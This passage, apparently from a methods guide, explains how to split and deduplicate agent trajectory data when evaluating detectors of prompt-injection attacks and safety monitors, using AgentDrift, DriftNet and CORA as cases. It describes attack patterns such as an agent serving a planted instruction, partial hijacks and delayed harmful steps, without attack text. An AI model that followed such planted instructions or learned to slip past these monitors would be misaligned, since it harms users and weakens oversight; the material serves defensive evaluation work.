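Trajectories can be grouped by task template or simulated world as well as by session. A *task template* is a pattern with details to fill in, such as "refund order X for customer Y", and many evaluators generate tasks this way. A simulated world is the invented user, company and contacts that the agent deals with, and several synthetic trajectories may share one. The claim an evaluation supports depends on which of these groups the split keeps together.

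| Unit kept in one set | What can still recur across sets | What the test result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Trajectory, session, task, world | Other steps of trajectories the detector has partly seen |
| Trajectory | Session, task, world | Further episodes from the same sessions |
| Session | Task, world | New sessions with familiar tasks and customers |
| Task template | World, and sometimes session | New kinds of task in familiar worlds |
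| Simulated world | Task | Familiar tasks for new customers and companies |
| Time period | Anything that lasts | Use in a later period |

All steps of a trajectory should stay together, even when the detector labels single steps. In the billing log, a split by step might put the edit to line 41 in the training set and the edit to line 44 in the test set, although both come from the same file and the same attempt. The test would then measure how well the detector labels the remaining steps of a partly labelled log, which hardly anyone needs it to do.

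A split by session also keeps trajectories and steps together, but the same template or world can appear in many sessions. The same refund task can occur in forty sessions, and the same invented customer can appear in every kind of task. Splitting by template therefore does not keep worlds separate, or vice versa.

A team that wants to make claims about new tasks for new customers has to hold out both templates and worlds, which leaves some of its data unused. Suppose it has 10 templates and 10 worlds, with one trajectory for each combination. If it holds out 2 templates and 2 worlds, it gets 4 test trajectories and 64 training trajectories. The team has to leave out the other 32 because each combines a held-out template with a training world, or a training template with a held-out world.

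A random split by session ignores time, so the detector can train on sessions that happened after the ones it is tested on. When the model provider's fault made nine of the billing team's sessions fail in one afternoon, all nine logs may have contained the same error message. A random split would probably put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, and the detector would get credit for recognising a fault it had already seen. If the team trains on earlier months and tests on later ones, the nine logs stay together.

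### When the customer's name gives the answer away

Training and test sets can have much in common even when no file appears in both. AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic trajectories by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, has a standard split of 8,775 training, 1,880 validation and 1,881 test trajectories. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked the whole collection and found no identifier in more than one set. But 1,868 of the 1,881 test trajectories take place in a world that also occurs in the training set.

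To measure the consequences, they wrote a lookup program that ignores everything the agent did. For each test trajectory, it finds the training trajectories with an identical world and predicts their most common category. If there are none, it predicts that the trajectory is harmless. They counted how often it correctly predicted whether an attack had succeeded.

| Domain | Test trajectories | World also in training set | Accuracy of the lookup |
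|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 390 | 390 | 47.7% |
| Banking | 321 | 317 | 96.9% |
| Web | 390 | 388 | 93.3% |
| Coding | 390 | 390 | 96.2% |
| Medical | 390 | 383 | 98.2% |
| All | 1,881 | 1,868 | 86.1% |

A program that always predicted "no successful attack" would be right 55.8% of the time. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's logistic regression was right about 73% of the time, according to its published counts. So on this test set, someone who knew only the customer's name and contacts would be more accurate than a program that checks where the agent sent its messages.

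This happened because the jobs that generated the trajectories started at the same time. The collection has four categories: harmless trajectories, successful attacks, attacks that the agent resisted, and harmless trajectories that look suspicious. Successful attacks come in three patterns, which makes six kinds of trajectory, and a separate job generated each kind in each domain. The six jobs in a domain were supposed to share a pool of 50 worlds, which the first job would create and save for the others. But every job that started before the pool was saved made its own. In banking, web, coding and medicine, most worlds therefore belong to a single kind of trajectory. If a banker appears in the training set only as the victim of successful attacks, the lookup can safely label the banker's test trajectories as attacks too.

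In email, the jobs started after the pool was on disk, so all six used the same 47 worlds, and knowing the world barely helps to predict the category. This explains why the lookup fails there, but not why it does worse than always answering "no successful attack". The category sizes probably explain that. Successful attacks are the largest of the four categories but still a minority, at 1,200 of the 2,600 email trajectories. The lookup will therefore predict an attack for most email worlds, and always predicting an attack would be right only 46% of the time.

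A feature shared by the training and test sets creates a shortcut only if it also predicts the label. Every world in the email test set occurs in the training set, but this does not help the lookup because the world does not predict the label. AgentDrift's task templates recur in all three sets, but they also predict the label poorly, because 248 of the 250 occur in all four categories.

A company could easily repeat the accident with real agents. If the billing team collected failed trajectories from a stress test that used one list of invented customers, and successful ones from a demonstration that used another, a detector could score well by learning which customers belong to which list.

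### Two remedies and their limits

Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend two remedies and ask anyone who publishes results on the collection to state which one they used. One is to anonymise the worlds with a program that replaces each name, company and address with a placeholder for its role, such as "the user", "a contact" or "an address outside the company". The program must keep the roles because they are often the evidence. For example, forwarding a file may be routine if it goes to a colleague but may be theft if it goes to an unknown address.

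The other remedy is to split by world, so that no world in the test set occurs in the training set. The detector can still learn names during training, but they won't help it in the test. A detector that relied on them would get a poor score, which would alert its developers to the problem. Anonymising also prevents the detector from learning names and lets the team keep its existing split, but it works only if the program finds every trace of identity in the free text. With a split by world, the team doesn't need to find those traces, but it needs to decide when two worlds are the same. An exact comparison would treat two records that differ only in their date as different worlds.

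Neither remedy removes what all the worlds share. In 28.9% of the observations with a planted instruction, that instruction names an address at the invented domain ext-audit.com. A detector that memorised the domain could find many attacks even in new worlds and new tasks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore also recommend masking such addresses in testing. No split of this collection can show how a detector would perform on another model's trajectories.

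### A detector tested on new tasks

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained and tested their detector, *DriftNet*, on a stricter split of the same collection, in which no task template appears in more than one set. DriftNet first uses an existing language model to convert the text of each step into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It adds four features that record whether the action involves an email address or a web link, and whether these lie outside the user's known world. A small neural network then processes the whole sequence, predicts whether an attack succeeded, and labels each step as harmless, as the point where the planted instruction enters, as serving the attacker, or as containing an instruction that the agent resisted.

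Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared 20 configurations on the validation set and ran the winner once on the 1,722 test trajectories. It caught 763 of 775 successful attacks and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947 trajectories. This gives an F1 score of 0.983. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.)

Memorised worlds might explain this result, though memorised tasks cannot, because the split separates only templates and the same worlds evidently appear on both sides. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain repeated the lookup on this split, it scored 86.9%, compared with 55.0% for always answering "no successful attack". The lookup gives that same answer for every unknown world, so it would have scored exactly 55.0% if no world had recurred.

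DriftNet's embeddings can reveal which world a trajectory comes from, because the text contains names, companies and addresses, though its four added features do not. Pinjari and Saint-Germain accept that this could explain part of the score, but give two reasons to think it does not explain all of it. The detector flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks and only 2.9% of the suspicious-looking harmless trajectories, which is better than the lookup could do. They also argue that world identity cannot explain how well DriftNet labels individual steps, because it does not determine where in a trajectory an attack begins.

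The argument about steps is weaker than it looks. In four domains, most worlds belong to one kind of trajectory, so a world's identity often reveals the pattern of the attack as well as its presence. The pattern nearly determines the step at which the planted instruction arrives. The instruction arrives at step 3 in 2,850 of the 3,136 trajectories where the agent serves the attacker to the end, and at step 2 in 2,397 of the 2,400 where the agent either returns to its task or later slips in a single harmful step. A program given only the pattern could therefore find the instruction in 95% of successful attacks across the collection, compared with 98.7% for DriftNet on the successful attacks in its test set.

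The results for email are better evidence. World identity reveals almost nothing about whether an email trajectory is an attack, so a detector that depended on it should do worse in email than in the other domains. DriftNet caught 98.7% of the email attacks and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the other email trajectories, for an F1 of 0.990, slightly above its overall score. It evidently does not need world identity to do well on this collection. It may still use identity in the other four domains, and in email it could benefit from regularities such as the recurring audit address. A test with anonymised or held-out worlds would show how much of the score remains, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain list both as future work.

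### Why two splits do not measure the effect of splitting

For comparison, Pinjari and Saint-Germain retrained their logistic regression on the split by template. Its results on the two splits can now be compared, but the difference is not necessarily due to the stricter split.

| Attacks caught by the logistic regression | Standard split | Split by task template |
|---|---|---|
| Agent serves the attacker to the end | 88.0% | 90.2% |
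| Agent returns to its task (partial hijack) | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| One harmful step, after a delay (delayed execution) | 23.1% | 17.1% |
| All successful attacks | 55.4% | 57.9% |

Chance is a simpler explanation than that reading, which implies, strangely, that holding out tasks made partial hijacks easier to catch and delayed executions harder. The two test sets contain different trajectories, and the rates for these patterns are based on few detections: 19 of 231 and 23 of 208 partial hijacks, and 31 of 134 and 20 of 117 delayed executions. With the simple standard error formula, each difference is only about 1 to 1.2 standard errors.

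This program is also poorly suited to measuring leakage between tasks. None of its six summary features, such as the number of steps and the number of messages to outside addresses, identifies a task or a world. It could therefore hardly memorise either, and its performance was unlikely to drop much when Pinjari and Saint-Germain held tasks out. DriftNet can memorise text, but they report its results only on the split by template. Isolating the effect of the split would require training DriftNet under both rules, with sets of the same size, and repeating each division several times.

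### Grouping by template and seed

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds grouping into its protocol from the start. It describes a safeguard for agents that operate a mobile phone. Before the agent taps, types or swipes, a trained model scores the risk of that action, and the system carries it out only if the score is below a calibrated threshold. Because successive actions in an episode are correlated, Feng and colleagues assign whole episodes to the training, calibration or test set. They also group episodes by task template and by initialisation seed, the number that fixes the simulated phone's starting state. No step from a template or starting state in the calibration set appears in the training or test set.

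The seed matters because two different tasks may start on the same phone, with the same contacts, messages and installed apps. A risk model could then learn that a certain contact on that phone is a scammer, the same kind of shortcut that AgentDrift's worlds allow.

Grouping keeps related steps from being split across CORA's data sets, but it does not make the steps within the calibration set independent. Feng and colleagues still compute the threshold by counting steps, and their guarantee requires the calibration steps and the next step to be exchangeable. Twenty steps from one episode may all be easy or all hard, much like the three identical scores per session in the billing example. Counting by episode or template would fit the grouping better.

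Their main test uses a separate benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks, which people wrote independently of the training and calibration data. This gives good evidence about unfamiliar tasks, but the better the benchmark represents a new kind of task, the less reason there is to expect the calibrated error rate to hold. To test on new tasks and still have reason to expect that error rate, a team can randomly divide templates from one large collection among the training, calibration and test sets. The test templates are then new but of the same general kind.

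### When a looser split does no harm

A strict split is not always necessary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, studied a program that steers a simulated agent through two rooms joined by a doorway. The program encodes each camera image as 192 numbers. To check whether these numbers contain the agent's position, Li and colleagues fitted a *probe*, a linear formula that predicts the position from them. They sampled 20,000 single moments from 10,000 recorded episodes, fitted the probe on 16,000 and tested it on the other 4,000. The typical error was about 1.8 pixels.

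The data are split by moment, so an episode can contribute to both the training and test sets. Given the size of the recordings, a test moment in an episode of average length has roughly an 80% chance of coming from the same episode as a training moment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the probe therefore does not measure generalisation to new episodes. They claim only that the encoding contains the position, and the split seems adequate for that. A linear formula with a few hundred coefficients cannot memorise 16,000 moments, and the sample includes only about two moments per episode, which will usually be many steps apart.

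Li and colleagues used a stricter check for their main result. Their method learns from the recordings how many steps separate two situations, and the controller uses this estimate to choose a route. When the method was trained on all the recordings, the agent reached its goal in 97.0% of test episodes. Li and colleagues then removed all 193 recordings that contained the start or goal of a test episode and trained the method again. The success rate was 96.7%, a difference well within the variation between their three repetitions.

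This overlap did no measurable harm, perhaps because the 193 recordings were less than 2% of the data and the training never used the outcomes of the test episodes. Li and colleagues could tell that it did no measurable harm only because they also ran the strict version. When the strict version is feasible, running both is more convincing than arguing about whether the overlap matters.

### Records or people

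Medical researchers have argued about how strictly to separate training and test data since before language-model agents existed. Wearable sensors and smartphones produce many records per person, and a researcher can split them *record-wise*, with records of the same person in both training and test sets, or *subject-wise*, with each person in one set only. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that test data should relate to training data in the same way as the data the program will receive in clinical use. A program that diagnoses new patients has no earlier records of them, so it should be tested with a subject-wise split. On a public data set and in a simulation, they found that record-wise splits often greatly overstated programs' accuracy. Almost half of the studies in their literature review had used record-wise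 splits.

The mechanism is the same as in AgentDrift. All of a person's records carry the same label, because each person either has the disease or does not. A program that recognises people by their gait can therefore diagnose them without learning anything about the disease.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) grew out of the peer review of that paper and includes a response from Saeb's team. Little argues that the subject-wise split is not always correct. Cross-validation assumes that held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data. If a study has few participants and they differ greatly, leaving one out may remove the only example of a certain kind of person from the training data. The program then fails on that person, and the estimated error is higher than it would be for a program trained on a fuller sample.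 Some programs also serve people whose data they already have, for example by tracking one patient's symptoms over months.

The point about known patients is correct, but it does not justify splitting the records at random. A program that tracks a patient will have that patient's past records and need to predict future ones. A random split can put a reading from 10:00 in the training set and one from 10:01 in the test set, which makes the prediction much easier. The test should keep the patient in both sets and split the records by date.

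Little's concern about small studies is stronger. A subject-wise split does tend to underestimate accuracy when there are few subjects, and a team with data from eight customers should expect this. But adding participants reduces that error, whereas adding more records per person doesn't stop a model from scoring well on a record-wise split by recognizing people from the training data. Underestimating accuracy is also safer than overestimating it for a detector that is supposed to catch attacks. The subject-wise split is therefore the better default when users will be new, provided that the team reports how many people or customers the estimate is based on.

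### Matching the split to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to agent benchmarks. It distinguishes four levels of generality, each of which requires different held-out data.

| What the developer claims the agent can do | What the benchmark should hold out |
|---|---|
| Handle one fixed distribution of tasks | New examples from that distribution |
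| Do one task, such as booking flights, as conditions change | Examples from a changed distribution |
| Handle a whole domain, such as using websites | Tasks |
| Work in any domain | Domains |

One example is an agent that did well on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as reaching a user's profile by adding the user's name to the web address. This works only as long as the site keeps its address format. Held-out tasks or a redesigned site would expose this limitation, but new examples of the same tasks would not.

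The same levels apply to detectors. DriftNet's split by template supports a claim about new tasks in its five domains. To support a claim about new domains, one could train it on four of the five and test it on the fifth.

The general rule is to list everything that will be new when the system is in use and to keep all trajectories that share one of those things in the same set. Anything that will be familiar in use may appear in more than one set. If several things will be new together, the test set has to hold them out together. If the data contain only one example of something, such as one generating model or one company, no split can support a claim about others, so the developer has to collect more data or make a narrower claim.

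How the billing team should split its data depends on where the detector will be used. If it will monitor new sessions for the same customers with the same kinds of ticket, a split by session is enough, with the latest sessions as the test set if the software changes often. If the company wants to sell the detector to other businesses, the team has to hold out whole businesses. It has data only from its own business, so for now it can make claims only about that one.

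## How duplicate input paths inflate the sample

Splitting by session helps only if the team knows which of its files record the same episode. The billing team passed 400 input paths to its program but has only 300 distinct trajectories. If a copy has a new session identifier, even a strict split by session can put it in the test set while the original is in the training set.

### Four kinds of repetition

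A *repeated path* is one address that appears more than once in the list, spelled the same way each time. In this command, `evaluate` stands for the team's program, and the third episode of session 12 goes in twice:

```
evaluate logs/s12-e3.json logs/s12-e4.json logs/s12-e3.json
```

Wildcards can easily list the same file twice, even though few people would type the same path twice. The command line replaces `logs/*.json` with every JSON file in the folder and `logs/s12-*.json` with the five files of session 12. A user who gives both patterns lists those five files twice.

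An *alias* is a different path to the same file:

```
evaluate logs/s12-e3.json /home/billing/logs/s12-e3.json
```

A relative path, which starts from the current folder, and an absolute path, which starts from the top of the disk, can be two names for the same file. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another, also gives a file a second name. If `logs/latest.json` is a link to the newest log, the pattern `logs/*.json` matches that log under both names. Overlapping wildcards can do the same if they write the folder differently, as `logs/*.json` and `./logs/s12-*.json` do.

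A *copied file* is a second file that contains the same record. Someone may have copied part of a collection to a backup folder, or exported the same session twice. The two files may not match exactly, because a new export can add a date or change the order of the fields.

Repeated paths, aliases and copied files always represent one episode. A *near-duplicate* is a trajectory that differs from another only in details irrelevant to the outcome, such as timestamps or identifiers. It may be a re-exported copy of the same episode or the record of a separate episode with the same events, and the text of the two logs may not show which.

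### How copied files arise

*TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a dedicated database for trajectories, partly because current systems scatter raw records and derived data across files, databases and scripts. Ordinary error handling can also create copies.

According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for the evaluation software Inspect, a user can retry an evaluation that fails partway. Inspect then reruns only the unfinished attempts and writes a new log, leaving the old one unchanged. An older edition of the documentation, UK AISI's *Eval Suites*, adds that Inspect copies the completed attempts into the new log. If a run of 50 attempts fails after 40 and a retry completes the rest, the folder holds one log with 40 completed attempts and another with 50. An analyst who loads both logs has 90 records of 50 attempts.

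Recovery after a crash can have a similar result because, by default, the manual recovery command keeps the incomplete log and writes a second file with "-recovered" in its name. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, the command for running several evaluations together deletes failed logs once a retry succeeds, which offers some protection unless the user switches this off.

Copies of this kind can bias the success rate as well as the error bar, because the attempts that finish before an interruption are not a random sample. Suppose 36 of the first 40 attempts succeed (90%), but only 4 of the last 10, which are longer and harder. The true success rate is 40 in 50, or 80%, but the two logs together contain 76 successes in 90 records, or 84%.

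Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, gives the general formula:

reported rate = (1 − d) × rate among distinct items + d × rate among the extra copies.

Here d is the share of all records that are extra copies. In the interrupted run, d is 40/90, and the formula gives 0.556 × 80% + 0.444 × 90% = 84%. The bias disappears only if the extra copies have the same success rate as the distinct items. We assumed this for the billing team, so its 80% rate is correct.

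Resumed sessions can cause double counting even when no file is duplicated. Anthropic's *Cost tracking* explains that when a developer resumes a session, the new call reports the cost of the whole session so far. If the first call costs $1.00 and the resumed one adds $0.50, the reports show $1.00 and $1.50. Adding them gives $2.50, although the session cost only $1.50.

### The error bar

A program that reads a trajectory twice gives it a weight of 2 in the average. If trajectory i has weight wᵢ and the outcomes are independent with variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is

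σ² × Σw² / (Σw)².

If independent outcomes each have variance σ², their average with weights w has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of n such outcomes has variance σ²/n, so the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². For the billing team, 200 trajectories have weight 1 and 100 have weight 2. The weights add up to 400 and their squares to 600, so the effective sample size is 400²/600, or about 267.

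The table compares this with other ways the same 300 trajectories could appear in the list. It does not account for any dependence between episodes in the same session.

| How the trajectories appear | Paths | Reported standard error (points) | Effective sample size | Actual standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each once | 300 | 2.3 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 100 of them twice | 400 | 2.0 | 267 | 2.4 |
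| All of them twice | 600 | 1.6 | 300 | 2.3 |
| One of them 101 times | 400 | 2.0 | 15 | 10.2 |

The team's estimate is slightly less precise than it would be without the copies, because equal weights give the most precise average of independent outcomes with the same variance. If every trajectory appears twice, the weights are still equal and only the reported error is wrong. If all 100 extra paths lead to one trajectory, that trajectory makes up a quarter of the average, and the other 299 can't offset an unusual outcome in it.

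The program's 95% interval, 80% plus or minus 3.9 points, would contain the true rate only about 89% of the time. This can change a conclusion. Suppose the company knows that its old agent succeeds 76% of the time. By the program's calculation, the 4-point difference is 2.0 standard errors, which is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Without the copies, the difference is 1.7 standard errors and is not significant at that level.

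Duplicates are a smaller problem for the team than correlation within sessions. Removing the duplicates raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.3 points, and a within-session correlation of 0.5 raises it further to 4.0.

### Rare events

Copies do more damage when the team wants to show that something almost never happens. Suppose a safety team runs 60 independent sessions and finds no policy violation in any of them. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

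1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

If the list contains each session five times, the program uses n = 300 and reports an upper bound of 1.0%.

If the true rate were 1.0%, 60 sessions would still produce a clean record 55% of the time, so a clean record hardly supports the smaller bound. In general, listing every session m times raises a supposed 5% risk of error to 0.05^(1/m).

Listing everything five times divides a standard error by √5, or about 2.2, but divides this bound by almost 5. Safety claims often depend on such bounds. For example, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a new model would repeat the decisions in 99 logged episodes, and it repeated none. They calculated an upper bound of 3.7% on the share it would repeat, using the two-sided version of the formula (with 0.025 in place of 0.05). If each episode had been listed five times, the same calculation would have given 0.7%.

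### Calibration thresholds

A calibration set that is too small should produce no threshold, but duplicates can make it appear large enough. If a team has 10 successful trajectories for calibration and lists each twice, the conformal rule for a 5% false alarm rate uses n = 20, and k is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, rounded up to 20. The program returns the 20th smallest score, which is the highest, and reports that false alarms will occur on at most 5% of successes.

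A new successful trajectory sets off a false alarm if it scores higher than all 10 distinct successful trajectories. If the 11 are exchangeable, the probability of this is 1/11, or 9.1%. The correct output is "too few data", because a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 distinct successes.

In a larger set, doubling every trajectory makes little difference because the scores keep their relative frequencies, but uneven copying can still move the threshold substantially. Suppose a team has 39 distinct successes, which is enough, plus 40 extra copies that all come from the lower-scoring half. This might happen if short, easy episodes finish before an interruption and a retry copies them. The program now has 79 scores and uses the 76th smallest as the threshold. Only three distinct successes score higher, so a new success sets off an alarm if it ranks among the top 4 of 40. The false alarm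 rate is therefore 10%, twice the reported rate.

### Copies on both sides of a split

If a team randomly divides its paths into three equal sets, the two copies of a trajectory land in different sets about two-thirds of the time. For the billing team, this separates roughly 67 of the 100 pairs.

Half of the 400 paths belong to a pair, and for a third of those in the test set, the other copy is in the training set. So about one test path in six leads to a trajectory that the detector has already seen with its label. If the detector classifies 80% of new trajectories correctly but has memorised its training data, its expected test score is

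(5/6) × 80% + (1/6) × 100% = 83.3%.

Researchers have measured this effect in images and computer code. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) examined CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10,000 test images each. A program found the most similar training image for every test image, and a person judged the closest pairs. Barz and Denzler counted exact copies, differently processed versions of the same shot, and different images that were hard to tell apart.

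| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Error rate of one network on the full test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Its error rate on test images with a duplicate in the training set | 0% | 2.9% |
| Average rise in error after replacement of the duplicates | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

The last row covers six networks, which Barz and Denzler tested again after replacing every duplicate in the test set with a new image. The duplicates had inflated the networks' scores but hardly changed their ranking, with only two networks swapping places on CIFAR-10. Barz and Denzler caution that all the networks they tested were large enough to memorise the training data, and that the duplicates may have put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

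Allamanis found larger effects in code. In JavaScript-150k, a collection of program files, a random split would leave about 24% of the test files with a near-duplicate in the training set. A simple language model predicted the next word or symbol correctly 55.1% of the time on a test set with such files and 49.1% without them. For names programmers had invented, removing those files lowered its accuracy from 17.7% to 8.6%. Larger versions of the model gained more from the duplicates, so they would bias a comparison between a large model and a small one in favour of the large one.

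The code collections that Allamanis studied had already been filtered for exact copies, so most of the remaining duplicates were files with small differences. In one Java collection, splitting by project lowered the share of test files with a near-duplicate in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%. A split by session could similarly leave copies on both sides if an export gave them new session identifiers.

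Overlap does not always matter. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) trained an image model on a collection of 300 million images and then adapted it to smaller tasks. Removing near-duplicates of the training images from the test sets barely changed the results, possibly because the overlap was with the general training data, from which the model may not have learned the labels that the later tests required. A failure detector that trains on a trajectory with its label is closer to the CIFAR case, but we can't infer from results for photographs how large the effect would be for agent logs.

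### Eight sessions with the same log

A faulty path can also attach one record to several episodes. In *9284, 446, 0*, Bob (2026) describes eight work sessions with three models and five kinds of work. All eight were recorded as having exactly 9,284 input tokens, 446 output tokens and no tokens read from the cache. The sessions were real and different, but their records all pointed to the same file, a nine-line log of Claude Opus 4.7 doing a toy programming task in an unrelated evaluation.

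The post explains how this happened:

1. A script chose a name for each session and expected to find the log in a folder of that name.
2. A second script, which started the agent, gave the session another name. The expected folder therefore never existed.
3. As a fallback, the first script took the most recently changed folder whose name began with the date, written as 2026-04-19.
4. The real sessions had folder names such as run-autonomous-20260419025443, which did not match. Evaluation folders did begin with the hyphenated date.

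After the daily evaluation ran, every new session therefore received the path to the latest evaluation log.

A grading program read this log eight times and gave it eight different grades. At most, those grades show how much the grader varies on one log, and they contain no information about the eight sessions. They were also fed to the algorithm that chose which model to use for later sessions, so three models were scored on a fourth model's work.

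The post reports 12 affected sessions that day and 136 affected records in total. The older records all have the same timestamp, and Bob says they "almost certainly" came from a different fault, in an import of old data. A repair script then found 19 wrong paths, corrected 18 and cleared the other one. The post does not explain how the 19 relate to the 136, or estimate how often the algorithm would have chosen a different model.

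This is a self-report, apparently by an AI agent. The website's profile page describes Bob as an agent that Erik Bjäreholt developed and that maintains the site. The post includes the faulty commands, so readers can check that they would cause the error, but the counts have not been independently confirmed. The case illustrates how the error can occur but is not evidence of how common it is.

The right repair is to find each session's own log or, failing that, to mark the log as missing. Deleting seven of the eight records would have removed seven sessions that took place and left the remaining one with another agent's log. If the fallback had left the path empty, the missing logs would have been marked from the start, and anyone who looked at the lower count would have noticed the problem.

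### Reruns that add no evidence

A second run of the agent can produce a file that adds nothing to the sample. Language models generate text using random numbers, which a program produces from a starting value called a seed. If the seed, model, inputs and numerical routines are all the same, the second run can produce the same text as the first.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced all 99 of their logged episodes by giving the model the recorded inputs and the original seeds. Suppose the billing team reruns its 300 episodes in this way and saves the results under new names. It then has 600 files with different dates, but the first 300 outcomes determine the other 300, so the sample size for the success rate is still 300.

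The same reruns are strong evidence that the team's system is reproducible, because each was a new test that could have failed, and all 99 matched.

Small technical changes can stop a model from reproducing its earlier outputs. After a change of numerical precision, the model reproduced only 1 of the 99 episodes, almost the same result as after the change of routines described earlier. Restarting the server can also change the outputs. In a check with a different model, all 40 test inputs gave the same output when repeated within one server process, but 14 gave different outputs across processes. A rerun with the same settings may therefore produce either a copy or a new trajectory.

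Reruns that differ from the original session are not necessarily independent observations. They may use the same seeds, follow the original for several steps and usually reach the same outcome. A team that wants new evidence about the agent's success rate should start new sessions with new seeds.

Unlike duplicates, retries after an error are new attempts, but they are not a fair sample of attempts. In its documentation, UK AISI warns that if a fault in the agent occurs only on certain inputs, retrying gives those inputs extra chances to succeed. It recommends checking whether the retried attempts have different results from the rest.

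### Identical logs that count separately

The opposite mistake is to delete real observations because they look alike. Suppose the billing agent's task is to check whether a customer has paid an invoice, and the team runs it in 50 independent sessions with new seeds. In 45 of them, the agent looks up the invoice and answers correctly, and the logs are identical apart from dates and identifiers. In the other five, it searches the wrong records, in a different way each time, and fails.

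The success rate on this task is 45 out of 50, or 90%. A program that keeps only one of the 45 matching logs would leave one success and five failures, a rate of 17%. Such a program deletes more successes when the agent succeeds more consistently.

The 45 logs are separate observations because each session could have gone differently, as five of them did. A copied file or an exact rerun with the same seed could not have differed from the original, so neither counts as a separate observation. The team therefore needs to know how each log was produced, including its session and seed.

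Removing similar trajectories can make sense for other purposes, such as training. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) describes a program that builds training data for a shopping agent by keeping one or two logged trajectories per problem, chosen for features such as a verification step. This gives the new agent varied examples of apparently careful work, but the success rate among the selected trajectories would be a poor estimate of how often the original agents succeeded.

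*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) prompts a language model to group risky trajectories for the same request if their tool calls overlap. Grouping prevents one risky course of action from filling a data set. But if an agent takes that course in 30 of 40 independent attempts, an estimate of the agent's risk has to count all 30.

Near-duplicates can therefore belong in the same set when the data is split, even if they count separately in a success rate. The shopping-agent project groups problems that might leak information to one another and assigns each whole group to training, evaluation or a reserve used for neither. If the billing team wants to test its detector on new kinds of task, it should likewise keep all 50 invoice logs in one set, because a detector trained on one of the 45 successes will recognise the rest.

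Allamanis makes an exception for programs that will process duplicates in use, such as one that recovers the original names in scrambled code, where the same libraries appear repeatedly. Similarly, if customers ask about invoices every day, the billing detector will process nearly identical logs every day, and a test of its performance for those customers should include such logs as often as they occur in use. This is a reason to keep the logs of separate sessions, but not to keep a second copy of the same file.

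## How to detect duplicates, shared sessions and leakage

An audit can find most of these faults before they affect a published number. It starts with quick file checks, moves on to session records, and ends with experiments. The pseudocode lists the steps in order.

```
files = []
for path in input_paths:
    real = resolve(path)                                 # 1
    if real in files: report_repeat(path)
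    else: files.append(real)

merge files with equal hash(contents)                    # 2
flag files with equal hash(stripped contents)            # 3
flag pairs whose text or tool calls overlap heavily      # 4

for each flagged group:                                  # 5
    compare sessions, start times, processes, tokens
    same episode: keep one file
    separate episodes: keep all files
    records missing: mark as unresolved

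assign whole sessions to sets
for level in file, session, template, world, source:     # 6
    stop if sets share a member that should be new

score a predictor that reads only identity               # 7
score the detector under random and grouped splits
plant markers and reorder new sessions                   # 8
```

### Identical files

Check 1 follows any symbolic links and converts each path to the full address of its file. This catches repeated paths and aliases but misses copied files, because each copy has its own address.

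Check 2 compares the contents of files by their *hashes*. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Files with identical contents always have the same hash, and with a standard function such as SHA-256, files that differ by even one character have different hashes in practice. The check therefore finds exact copies even when their names differ. It can also match files that are not copies, such as the empty logs of ten sessions that crashed, so the team should set empty files aside first.

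The team should also compare the labels within each group of copies, as *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) does in an audit of the UCR archive of time-series data. If one copy of a billing log has the label "success" and the other "failure", at least one label is wrong.

Check 2 misses copies that differ by even one character. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) shows two Android apps with different SHA-256 hashes that produce identical images. One is in the training set of a published benchmark and the other is in its test set. A detector that reads the images receives the same input in training and testing, so a team should hash what its detector reads as well as the raw file.

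Check 3 removes timestamps and identifiers, then hashes again. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes a way to find such details by counting how often each word, symbol or number appears across trajectories. Random identifiers almost never recur, while boilerplate is in nearly every log.

Removing too much detail creates false matches. If the team deletes every number, a refund of $5 matches a refund of $500. Replacing only the identifiers with "ID1", "ID2" and so on, in order of appearance, is safer and preserves whether two steps concern the same order. Hashing only the question would also create false matches, because every attempt at the same task would look like a duplicate. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, hashes a question together with its answers.

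A match at this stage suggests duplication but doesn't prove it. *Trident* (2026) describes a collection of trajectories from simulated network attacks and defences. None of the 3,556 training logs from one simulator is an exact duplicate of another. The paper reports 2,570 distinct sequences once host names, network addresses and step numbers are removed and only the types of action are kept. The other 986 logs repeat one of these sequences, but they may be separate episodes in which the same program made the same moves, since only five strategies generated all the logs.

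### Similar files

Check 4 detects logs that overlap without being identical. The usual measure is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements in the two sets combined. For agent logs, the elements can be short runs of words or tool calls.

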